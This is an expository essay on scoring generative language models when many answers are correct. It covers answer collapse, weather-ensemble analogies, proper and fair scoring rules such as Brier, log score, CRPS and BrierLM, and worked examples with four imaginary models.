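# Scoring Generative Models When Many Different Answers Are Correct

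## Answers as a distribution: the background

A generative language model writes text in reply to a prompt. Many tests of such models use questions with one correct answer, so a tester can mark each reply right or wrong. But a request for a story, a shop name or a research idea has many good answers. Marking the replies one at a time misses how they vary, which matters when one person asks more than once or many people ask the same thing. To score a model properly on such requests, an evaluator has to look at the whole range of answers it gives and how often it gives each one.

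In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world" at default settings. The vast majority of the replies were "Valparaíso, Chile", with or without a user's chat history. Valparaíso is a good answer, so a marker who saw only one of these replies would give it full credit and could notice the fault only by comparing several replies.

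Generative models can concentrate on a few of many valid answers, which is usually called collapse, and this happens across models and prompts. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short prompts such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each, and counted the one-word answers. Pooled across models, 95% of the trees named were oaks. When asked to "pick a word", the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In a published survey that Parikh used for comparison, only 31% of people gave oak as their first tree.

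### From next words to a distribution over answers

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure until the reply is complete. This is sampling. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole reply y, made of tokens y₁ to y_d, to a prompt x:

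p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_d | y₁, …, y_{d−1}, x)

The model has some probability of producing each possible reply, though there are too many replies to list. Several wordings can carry the same answer ("Oak", "An oak tree."). The model distribution, P, gives each answer the total probability of all its wordings. The target distribution, Q, is the probability each answer should have.

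Users can often change P without retraining the model by adjusting a setting called temperature. The model computes a raw number z for each token, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Setting T = 1 leaves P unchanged. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens, and near zero the model picks the most likely one every time. A higher temperature makes rare tokens more likely, including ones that lead to nonsense, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that much of the probability goes to those tokens instead of to the neglected valid answers.

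P also depends on how the evaluator asks. In Parikh's census, "Name a gemstone" produced diamond 30% of the time, while "a precious stone" produced it 88% of the time. A companion experiment, *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026), found that the share of "serendipity" answers rose from 41% to 64% when the prompt asked for JSON, a format that other software can read. The evaluator may not even control the temperature. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, 47 of the 105 services returned answers as varied as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. An evaluator therefore measures the distribution of one model, behind one service, for one exact prompt.

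Part of the collapse comes from post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. According to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), these stages often concentrate a model's distribution on a single dominant answer, which does little harm on tests with only one correct answer. The model may still know about the variety it no longer produces. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models that fail to produce a distribution by repeated sampling can still describe it on request.

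### Ensemble forecasts of the weather

Weather forecasters faced a similar problem long before language models. They can observe only part of the present atmosphere, and small initial errors grow into large differences later. A single run of a weather model shows one way the week might go, but not how likely it is. Forecasting centres therefore run the model many times with slightly different starting conditions or numerical versions of the physics, as *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (Lerch and Thorarinsdottir, 2018) describes. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issues an ensemble with 50 such members, and there is no reason to pick one over the others as "the" forecast. Developers of AI weather models still compare their systems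 with this ensemble, as in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026).

GenCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, generates each forecast in its ensemble by random sampling, much as a language model generates replies. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) used it to make retrospective forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which hit Japan in October 2019. The storm tracks varied widely in forecasts starting seven days before landfall and were close together in those starting one day before. The wide spread at seven days was appropriate, since a narrow one would have implied unjustified confidence.

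That spread helps people decide when to act. Price and colleagues consider a heatwave for which preparing costs one twentieth of the loss that an unprepared population would suffer. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the heatwave exceeds 5%, so it would be enough for three members out of 50 to predict one. A single forecast of "no heatwave" would hide that risk. A single forecast from an AI weather model can also be blurred, because developers have typically trained these models to minimise the squared error of one forecast. The safest way to do that is to predict the average of all the plausible outcomes, which produces a map that doesn't correspond to any particular weather.

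An ensemble can have the wrong spread, and Lerch and Thorarinsdottir note that raw ensembles tend to be too narrow. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines the two terms forecasters use to describe an ensemble's quality. Calibration is the statistical agreement between the forecast distributions and the outcomes. If an ensemble is calibrated, the real outcome looks like one more draw from the forecast. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, and it can be measured from the forecasts alone, whereas checking calibration also requires the outcomes.

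Neither calibration nor sharpness is enough by itself. A forecaster who always names a single temperature is as sharp as possible and usually wrong. Gneiting and colleagues show the opposite case by simulating 10,000 occasions. On each, they draw a number μ, which stands for the current state of the atmosphere, and then draw the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ with variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues exactly that curve. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, a curve centred on zero with variance 2. Both pass the standard check of calibration, although the second gives no information specific to any particular day. Gneiting and colleagues therefore set the goal of "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". They conjecture, but do not prove, that a forecaster who fully achieves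 this is the ideal forecaster.

### How far the parallel holds

Sampling a language model M times on one prompt also produces an ensemble. The prompt corresponds to the day, each sampled answer to a member, and the reference answer to the observed weather. The reference answer is one answer drawn from the target distribution, usually written by a person. Calibration means that, over many prompts, the reference answer would not stand out if it were mixed in with the model's samples. A model that nearly always answers Valparaíso is like a weather centre that issues 50 almost identical runs.

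Choosing a target distribution for a model's answers is difficult. People who score forecasts don't choose the outcomes. They see only one outcome per day and never the true distribution behind it, which Gneiting and colleagues call hypothetical, so they pool many days and compare forecasts with outcomes. For a single prompt, an evaluator can collect answers from hundreds of people, but has to decide which people to ask. The survey behind Parikh's comparison covered American undergraduates around 2004, and 66% of them named the United States when asked for a country. The models named it twice in 820 answers, and I doubt many users outside the United States would count that as a defect.

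For some prompts, no population supplies a standard. A request for a random city might mean that every city should be equally likely, or that a city's chance should grow with its number of residents. How to choose Q is a separate dispute, and the example below takes Q as given.

Sharpness also has to be reinterpreted for generative models. A forecaster gets sharper by learning more about the day, but "Name a tree" has many correct answers however much a model knows. Here, the prompt determines how narrow the range of correct answers is. "Name a tree that bears cones" rules out oak, and a model that still gave the same mixture of trees would resemble the climatological forecaster. A model is as sharp as calibration allows when it responds to everything the prompt specifies and keeps the variety that the prompt leaves open.

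### Four imaginary models

One small example makes the scores easy to compare. A prompt has four valid answers, A, B, C and D, and one invalid answer, X. The target distribution is Q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0), in that order. Four imaginary models answer the prompt:

| | A | B | C | D | X | Chance of matching one reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target Q | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | |
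| Collapsed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Matched | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Careless | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Matched has calibrated diversity, meaning its answers vary as much as the target does. Even makes no errors but gives D two and a half times as often as it should. Careless is the most varied of the four, and a fifth of its answers are wrong.

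The last column shows the most obvious score. An evaluator takes one reference answer, draws one sample from the model and awards a point if the two agree. Both are A with probability P(A) × Q(A), and the average score is the sum of these products over all the answers. Matched scores 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Collapsed agrees whenever the reference is A, which has probability 0.40. Even scores 0.25 whatever the reference is, and Careless scores 0.20.

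The score ranks Careless last and Matched above Even, but it wrongly ranks Collapsed, which has no variety, above Matched, which reproduces the target exactly. Each unit of probability that a model moves from B to A loses 0.3 points and gains 0.4, so moving all of it always raises the score. More data would only make the evaluator surer of the wrong ranking. With 1,000 prompts of this kind, the standard error of each average is about 0.015. If the target were flat, with 0.25 on each valid answer, Collapsed and Even would tie at 0.25, and the score could not detect collapse.

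A random sample matches the reference with the probability that the model gives to the reference, so the average match is the average of that probability, a score forecasters know in another form. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, call the equivalent for continuous quantities the Naive Linear Score and show that it favours a narrow forecast placed where outcomes are most likely. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give an example with outcomes from a standard normal distribution. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, and rules out everything else, averages about 0.36 on this score, while the correct distribution averages 0.28.

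The same weakness matters when developers use a score to choose or train models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* points out that if training rewards each answer separately, the optimal strategy is to repeat the single best answer. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay about 2024-generation models, similarly criticises benchmarks for neither measuring nor penalising collapse because they treated samples in isolation.

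Any replacement for single-reference matching has to be judged by its optimum, the distribution that earns the best average score, and by how someone could game it, raising the score without bringing the answers closer to what it is meant to measure. The optimum for single-reference matching is Collapsed, whereas under a proper scoring rule no distribution can beat the target. Lowering the temperature is enough to game single-reference matching. If each answer is a single token, halving the temperature from 1 changes Matched's probabilities to roughly (0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03, 0) and raises its score from 0.30 to 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, the score approaches Collapsed's 0.40.

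Scores also differ in the data they need. Matching needs only one reference answer and one sample per prompt, which is much of its appeal. Other scores may require many samples, the model's own probabilities, a measure of similarity between texts or a judge of validity. A small sample can miss answers that the model sometimes gives. In eight draws from Matched, D fails to appear 43% of the time, and an evaluator who saw only eight draws without D could easily conclude that the model never gives it.

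## Proper scoring rules computed from samples

Under single-reference matching, a model gets its best score by always giving the most likely answer, which is the wrong behavior to reward. The meteorologist Glenn Brier tackled the same problem in 1950. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits him as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Later statisticians turned that aim into the definition of a proper scoring rule.

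A scoring rule is a function S(P, y) that takes a predicted distribution P and an observed outcome y and returns a number. If the outcomes come from Q, the average score is

S(P, Q) = Σ Q(y) × S(P, y), summed over all outcomes y.

Gneiting and Raftery, who treat higher scores as better, call a rule proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Because the condition covers every Q, an evaluator can rely on the inequality without knowing the target distribution.

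A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper can let a model with no variety tie with the target. Gneiting and Raftery list one such rule, which awards a point whenever the model's most likely answer equals the reference, as many tests with one right answer do. On the example prompt, Matched and Collapsed both have A as their most likely answer, so both average 0.40, the highest average any model can get.

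Propriety also applies only to average scores. Collapsed can score higher than Matched under a strictly proper rule on a single prompt where the reference is A, but it loses that advantage on prompts where the reference is a different answer.

### The logarithmic score and perplexity

The logarithmic score is log P(y), the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reference answer. Its average splits into two parts:

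Σ Q(y) log P(y) = Σ Q(y) log Q(y) − Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) / P(y)]

The first part doesn't depend on the model. The sum subtracted from it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from Q. It is never negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t. With t = P(y)/Q(y), averaging over Q shows that minus the divergence is at most ΣP − ΣQ, which is at most zero. Equality requires P = Q, so the score is strictly proper.

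With logarithms to base 2, the averages on the example prompt are −1.85 bits for Matched, −2 for Even and −2.32 for Careless. The average for Collapsed is minus infinity, because Collapsed gives zero probability to the 60% of references that are not A.

Developers already use this score in the form of perplexity, which *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. Lower is better. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, a text's logarithmic score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Averaging over the tokens and reversing the sign gives the cross-entropy, and exponentiating that gives the perplexity. If each answer on the example prompt is one token, Matched has a perplexity of 3.6, Even 4 and Careless 5. A perplexity of 4 is the uncertainty of a fair choice among four options.

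Perplexity is hard to use on generated answers because the evaluator has to feed the reference answer to the model and read off the probability of each token. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, but commercial services often don't permit it. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), some return log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens and others return none. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes closed services that return log-probabilities for text the model has just generated but not for text the evaluator supplies, such as a reference answer.

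When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of an answer is a sum over every train of thought that could lead to it, each weighted by its own probability (*Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, 2025). *Why Reasoning Matters?* (2025) calls listing all these paths intractable, so the probability is difficult to compute even when the model's weights are open.

The logarithmic score also depends on the exact string, while the target distribution is over answers. Suppose two models have the same distribution over trees, and both name the oak 40% of the time. When they do, one always writes "Oak", and the other writes "Oak" half the time and "An oak tree." the other half. If the reference is "Oak", the second model scores one bit lower only because its wording varies. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer would fix this, but nobody can list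 every wording of a story or a research idea.

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, evaluators usually estimate them from samples, which they can group by meaning. But a score computed from the logarithm of a sampled frequency can be badly wrong. Eight draws from Matched often contain no D, and if the reference is D, this perfect model then scores minus infinity.

No formula applied to a fixed number of samples can give an unbiased estimate of the log score −ln P(y), where P(y) is the model's probability of the reference answer y. The average of anything calculated from M independent samples is a polynomial of degree at most M in the model's probabilities, and the logarithm is not a polynomial. An evaluator could instead keep sampling until the reference appears. If it first appears on draw N, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1) has an average of exactly −ln P(y). However, an answer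 with a probability of one in a million takes a million draws on average to appear.

The same reasoning explains why single-reference matching failed. The average of any score computed from one sample and one reference is linear in P, and a linear function over probability distributions always has a maximum at a distribution that puts all the probability on one answer. So no score that uses one sample per prompt can be strictly proper. Two samples make it possible to compute a quadratic score, such as Brier's.

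### The Brier score from two samples

In its reward form, the Brier score is

Brier(P, y) = 2P(y) − Σ P(x)²

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. The first term rewards probability placed on the reference. The second is the chance that two independent samples from the model agree, so it is a charge for concentration. Collapsed pays the maximum charge of 1, while Careless pays 0.20.

To find the optimum, average over references drawn from Q. The first term becomes 2 Σ P(x)Q(x). Since (P − Q)² = P² − 2PQ + Q², the average is

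Σ Q(x)² − Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]²

The first sum doesn't depend on the model. The second is a sum of squares, so it is zero when P = Q and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, and the second sum is how much worse any other model scores in expectation.

For the example target, Σ Q(x)² is 0.30, and Matched averages that score. Even is off by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15 on the four valid answers. The squares of these errors sum to 0.05, so Even averages 0.25. Careless loses 0.10 and averages 0.20. Collapsed is off by 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The squares sum to 0.50, so it averages −0.20. Careless, the most varied model, and Collapsed, the least varied, both score below Matched and Even.

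An evaluator can estimate this score without knowing P. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure that uses two samples, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from the model for the same prompt. The evaluator starts from zero, adds one point if x₁ equals the reference y, adds another if x₂ equals y, and subtracts one if x₁ equals x₂.

The average of this count is exactly the Brier score. Each sample equals y with probability P(y), so the two additions contribute 2P(y) on average. The two samples both equal a given answer x with probability P(x)², so the chance of a subtraction is the sum of P(x)² over all x. A single count is a very rough estimate, but it is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average.

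The count is 1 if one or both samples match the reference. When both match, the deduction for identical samples cancels the extra point. If neither matches, the count is 0 when the two samples differ and −1 when they are the same.

| | Probability of 1 (a match) | Probability of 0 (two different misses) | Probability of −1 (the same miss twice) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
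| Even | 0.4375 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Careless | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Collapsed | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

The target is the best distribution only if the deduction for a repeat is exactly one point. If an evaluator who worries about collapse subtracts two points instead, the best distribution on the example prompt becomes (0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10), which gives the invalid answer X a tenth of the time. If the evaluator subtracts only half a point, the best distribution is about (0.53, 0.33, 0.13, 0, 0), which never gives D. Anyone who adds a bonus for variety to an accuracy score and picks its weight by feel is likely to introduce one of these distortions.

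Lowering the temperature was enough to game single-reference matching, but it makes the score worse here. Halving Matched's temperature from 1 lowers its Brier score (higher is better) from 0.30 to 0.27.

The proof assumes that x₁ and x₂ are independent, so the samples have to come from separate conversations. If the evaluator asks for two answers in one reply, a model can coordinate them. A model that always replies with A and B never repeats itself and matches the reference 70% of the time, so it averages 0.70, far above the maximum of 0.30 for independent samples. A service that returns the same saved text for a repeated prompt would cause the opposite error, making Matched look like Collapsed.

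Two samples also give a noisy estimate. With 1,000 prompts like the example, the gap of 0.05 between Matched and Even has a standard error of about 0.034, and Even would come out ahead about 7% of the time. Most of this noise comes from sampling the models' answers, and the standard error would fall to about 0.006 if the evaluator knew the models' probabilities. Drawing more answers per prompt brings the standard error closer to 0.006. The estimate stays unbiased if the evaluator averages the matches over all samples and the repeats over all pairs of different samples.

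Brier scores from different sets of prompts are not comparable, because the ceiling Σ Q(x)² varies. It is 0.30 here but only 0.01 for a prompt with 100 equally likely answers. A second independent reference answer can correct for this. It matches the first with probability Σ Q(x)², so subtracting the model's score from 1 if they match, or from 0 if they don't, gives an unbiased estimate of the model's squared error. Forecasters more often divide a model's improvement over some baseline by the largest possible improvement, which gives a "skill score". Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper, although for the Brier version the benefit of gaming them shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

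### BrierLM: the score applied to running text

Shao and colleagues needed the two-sample method because they could not compute perplexity for their model. The model generates text by predicting vectors that each represent several tokens, and it can sample a vector but cannot calculate how likely that vector was.

They call their measure BrierLM. It compares short runs of tokens with the text that really comes next. Brier-1 applies the two-sample estimator to single tokens, and Brier-2, Brier-3 and Brier-4 do the same for runs of two, three and four tokens, counting a run as a match only if all of it is identical. BrierLM is the geometric mean of the four averages multiplied by 100:

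BrierLM = 100 × (Brier-1 × Brier-2 × Brier-3 × Brier-4)^(1/4)

To check the measure, Shao and colleagues computed both BrierLM and cross-entropy for ordinary language models at many points during training. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, was −0.966. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was −0.991. Both are negative because better models have higher BrierLM and lower cross-entropy. BrierLM therefore ranked the models in almost the same order as cross-entropy, using only samples instead of the models' probabilities.

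The scores look low. An ordinary model with 281 million parameters scored 6.05, one with 849 million scored 8.98, and the largest vector-based model, with 1.82 billion, scored 8.53. Even a perfect model would score below 100, because real text can continue in many ways and two faithful samples of four tokens would seldom match.

This is good evidence that the estimator works, but the models were all trained to imitate the same kind of text and differed mainly in size and training time. None had been post-trained as an assistant, and collapse often begins during post-training. The test also covers at most four tokens and treats two wordings of the same idea as different.

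The geometric mean can give a bad model a high score. As long as all four averages are positive, the target earns the highest value, because it maximises each of them. But a Brier score can be negative, and the product of four negative numbers is positive. A model with Collapsed's score of −0.20 on all four parts would get a BrierLM of 20 by the formula as written, more than twice the best value in Shao and colleagues' comparison. Evaluators who use BrierLM should look at the four parts separately.

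### The CRPS and the energy score

The Brier score treats every miss alike. That is harsh on a forecaster who predicts 19 degrees when the temperature turns out to be 20. For numerical outcomes, meteorologists usually use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, for which lower is better. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx

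where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome turned out to be at most x and 0 if it didn't. At each threshold x, the forecast amounts to a yes-or-no prediction that the outcome will not exceed x, and the square is the Brier penalty for that prediction. The integral adds the penalties over all thresholds. A forecast that is slightly off goes wrong only at the few thresholds between the forecast and the outcome.

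Gneiting and Raftery also give a form that needs only samples:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here E denotes an average, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The score is the mean distance from the samples to the outcome, minus half the mean distance between samples. In *Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification with a Single Deterministic Neural Network*, Kanazawa and Gupta (2022) compare the first term to a force that pulls every sample towards the outcome, and the second to a force that pushes the samples apart.

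If an ensemble of three samples forecasts 2, 4 and 6 and the outcome is 5, the distances to the outcome are 3, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.67. The distances between samples, over all nine ordered pairs including each sample paired with itself, add up to 16, so their mean is 1.78 and half of it is 0.89. The CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78.

The integral gives the same result. The penalty is (1/3)² from 2 to 4, where the ensemble gives a one-in-three chance of an outcome that low. It is (2/3)² from 4 to 5 and (1/3)² from 5 to 6. Multiplying each penalty by the length of its interval and adding gives 2/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 7/9, or about 0.78.

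If all three forecasts had equalled their average of 4, the second term would be zero and the CRPS would be 1, the absolute error. A forecaster can therefore compare an ensemble with a single forecast in the same units, such as degrees or metres per second. The calculation above treats the three samples as the whole forecast. If they are a few draws from a wider distribution, pairing each sample with itself understates the spread. Fair scores remove this bias.

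The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, for much the same reason as the Brier score. If F(x) and G(x) are the forecast and true probabilities that the outcome is at most x, the average CRPS is the integral of (F − G)² plus the integral of G(1 − G). The first integral is zero only when the forecast is right, and the second does not depend on the forecast.

Most answers to prompts are not numbers, so the useful step is to replace |X − y| with another distance. Gneiting and Raftery's energy score does this for vectors. In the lower-is-better form it is

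ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β

where ‖X − y‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance and β is a number between 0 and 2. With one dimension and β = 1, this is the CRPS. The score is strictly proper for every β strictly between 0 and 2 but not at β = 2, where it reduces to the squared distance between the outcome and the mean of the forecast. A forecaster could then give the average every time and tie with the correct distribution.

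Kernel scores extend the same formula to any kind of object, including text, given a suitable function h(x, y) for how different two objects are. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that, for h to be suitable, it must be possible to place every object at a point in some space, perhaps with infinitely many dimensions, so that h is the squared straight-line distance between the points. The model's distribution and the target distribution then each have an average position, and the model's expected loss beyond the unavoidable minimum depends only on the distance between the two. The score is always proper, but it is strictly proper only if different distributions always have different average positions. A given measure of distance between texts may or may not meet these conditions.

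The simplest choice is a distance of 0 between equal answers and 1 between unequal ones. The mean distance to the reference is then 1 − P(y), and the mean distance between samples is 1 − Σ P(x)². Substituting these gives

1 − P(y) − ½ [1 − Σ P(x)²] = ½ [1 − Brier(P, y)]

Apart from a change of sign and scale, the Brier score is the energy score's formula applied to answers that are either the same or different. On the example prompt, Matched averages 0.35, Even 0.375, Careless 0.40 and Collapsed 0.60, the same order as before. If we picture each answer as a corner of a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, a model's average position determines its exact probabilities, so the score is strictly proper.

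### Should the answers that did not occur count?

Statisticians disagree about whether a score should depend on anything besides the probability of what happened. A local score depends only on that probability. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo's argument that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they place close to the true value. Bernardo proved that, under smoothness conditions, every proper local score for a continuous quantity is the logarithmic score, up to a scale factor and a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. The Brier score, the CRPS and the energy score are nonlocal because each also depends on how the forecast spreads the rest of its probability.

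Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, gives the fullest defence of the logarithmic score. In one example, he compares two forecasts of the same shape, each with two humps and a gap between them. The outcome falls in the gap of the first forecast and under a hump of the second. The first forecast gave the outcome almost no probability, yet it gets the better CRPS, because a forecast's CRPS is lowest when the outcome lies at the forecast's median, however unlikely the forecast made that value.

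The Brier score can fail in a similar way. Suppose one model answers the example prompt with A 80% of the time and D 20%, while another gives A, B, C and X 25% each. If the reference is D, the first model scores −0.28 and the second −0.25, so the second model scores higher even though it never answers D.

A defender of nonlocal scores can reply that such cases average out, since the average score ranks models only by their closeness to the target. On the example target, the second of those two models is closer. Du makes a stronger point about developers who cannot reach the target. If the outcome is always near 0 and the only available forecast has two humps, choosing its position by average CRPS puts the gap between the humps at 0, so almost every outcome falls in the gap.

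Du also argues that the logarithmic score has a clear meaning. An advantage of one bit means that a forecast gave the outcomes twice as much probability, as a geometric average. Expressing the outcome on another scale doesn't change how the logarithmic score ranks forecasts, but it can change how the CRPS ranks them. In Du's example, the forecast with the better CRPS changes when the wind speed passes 11.5. If the same forecasts are expressed as wind power, which grows with the cube of speed, the change comes at a power equivalent to a speed of 11.9. For text, the choice of distance can change the ranking in the same way.

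Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, criticizes how the score treats rare events. He considers an event with a probability of 1/10, for which one forecaster always says 0 and another always says 1/4. The Brier score favours the first, since the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0225. Jewson calls the first forecast a disaster because it rules out something that happens one time in ten. His numbers match answer D in the example, which has a target of 0.1 and which Even gives a quarter of the time.

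However, that severity can be a reason to ignore the logarithmic score when choosing between two models. A fifth model, with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0), never makes an error and is close to the target, but it never gives D. Its Brier score is 0.28, better than Even's. Its average logarithmic score is minus infinity, which is worse than that of Careless, a model that is wrong a fifth of the time.

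Gneiting and Raftery defend the CRPS mainly by arguing that forecasters should get credit for a near miss, which no local score can give. Du disputes that the CRPS reliably gives this credit, and his two-humped example supports him. Gneiting and Raftery also report that the logarithmic score could be gamed in a 2005 forecasting competition. The quantities being predicted could take only certain values, but competitors submitted smooth density curves, which have no upper limit, so they could gain by putting tall spikes on the possible values. This trick doesn't work for exact strings of text, because their probabilities cannot exceed 1.

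The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking even with unlimited data. Du considers outcomes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and two correctly centred forecasts, one too wide and one too narrow. If their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, the wide forecast scores better on the average logarithmic score (2.5 bits against 3.2, where lower is better), but the narrow one scores better on the average CRPS (0.61 against 0.66, where lower is also better). Propriety guarantees only that the correct distribution scores better than both.

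Such reversals occur in practice. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) tested models that predict numerical values on 101 datasets and found that the rankings shifted with the scoring rule. It also cites a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which rankings by the Brier and logarithmic scores had a correlation of only 0.15. Shao and colleagues' figure of −0.991 came from essentially the same pair of scores, so how closely the scores agree depends on which models are being compared.

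The difference matters most for rare answers to open-ended prompts. Suppose one answer has a target probability of 0.5 and 500 others share the rest equally, at 0.001 each. A model gives the common answer the right probability but produces only ten of the other 500. It misses 98% of the rare answers, yet its Brier score falls by only 0.0245, half of what Even loses. Its logarithmic score is minus infinity. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can report both scores, as Du recommends. An evaluator with only samples has to use the Brier score or a related score, and a good result will then mostly reflect the common answers.

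## Fair scores for small numbers of samples

Instead of using the two-sample count, an evaluator could take the more obvious approach of putting each answer's share of the samples into the Brier score formula in place of the model's probability for that answer. If two samples from Matched are A and C, A and C each get a share of one half. This uncorrected score is too low on average, and the target no longer earns the best score.

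The error is in the charge for concentration, Σ P(x)², which is the chance that two independent samples agree. Squaring the shares is like picking one of the M samples at random, putting it back and picking again. In M of the M² possible picks, the evaluator gets the same sample twice, and a sample always agrees with itself. The computed charge therefore averages

1/M + (1 − 1/M) × Σ P(x)²

Every model loses the 1/M, whatever its answers, and the penalty for real repeats shrinks to (M − 1)/M of its proper size. With two samples that is one half, which is equivalent to subtracting only half a point for a repeat. The table gives the average uncorrected scores on the example prompt. Its second row is the sharper distribution that scores better under the half-point rule.

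| | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples | Exact Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | −0.050 | 0.125 | 0.213 | 0.300 |
| Sharper (0.53, 0.33, 0.13, 0, 0) | −0.027 | 0.120 | 0.193 | 0.267 |
| Even | −0.125 | 0.063 | 0.156 | 0.250 |
| Careless | −0.200 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Collapsed | −0.200 | −0.200 | −0.200 | −0.200 |

With two samples, the sharper distribution beats Matched despite never giving D, and Collapsed ties with Careless. More samples reduce the bias but don't remove it. With four samples, the highest-scoring distribution is about (0.45, 0.32, 0.18, 0.05, 0), and with eight it gives D 8% of the time instead of 10%. Comparisons are also misleading when evaluators draw different numbers of samples, since Matched with four samples scores lower than Even with eight.

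### Ferro's correction

Forecasters have this problem with small ensembles. *On the effect of ensemble size* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) showed that the CRPS, the distance-based score for numerical outcomes, is too high when computed from M members. The excess is the mean distance between two members divided by 2M. A lower CRPS is better, so this excess is a penalty, and it is larger for more varied ensembles. *Ensemble forecasts*, a page in the documentation of the scoringrules software library, extends the result to every kernel score that uses a suitable distance.

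*Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) gives a simple example. An event has a probability of 1/4, and the ensemble has one member, which either predicts the event or doesn't. If the member is drawn with the correct probability, its average squared error is 3/8. If it never predicts the event, its average squared error is only 1/4, so the score favours a forecaster who rules the event out.

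The bias can be large for continuous outcomes too. Ferro considers outcomes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and calculates the ensemble standard deviation that gives the best average uncorrected CRPS. It is 0.38 with two members, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. Even with 50 members, it is 0.96.

Ferro calls a score fair if its average, taken over both the random outcome and the random ensemble members, is best when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome. A proper scoring rule evaluates a distribution that the forecaster states, whereas a fair score evaluates the unobserved distribution the members were drawn from.

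To make the CRPS fair, the evaluator leaves out the pairs in which a sample meets itself. The sum of distances between members stays the same, but the evaluator divides it by the M(M − 1) pairs of different members instead of by M²:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − [1 / (2M(M − 1))] Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

In the earlier case of samples 2, 4 and 6 with an outcome of 5, half the mean distance between samples rises from 16/18, or 0.89, to 16/12, or 1.33, and the score falls from 0.78 to 0.33. The same change makes the Brier score fair, and for M = 2 it gives the two-sample count. No correction is possible with a single sample. Ferro shows that the only fair scores are then trivial ones, which cannot distinguish a good forecast from any other with the same possible outcomes.

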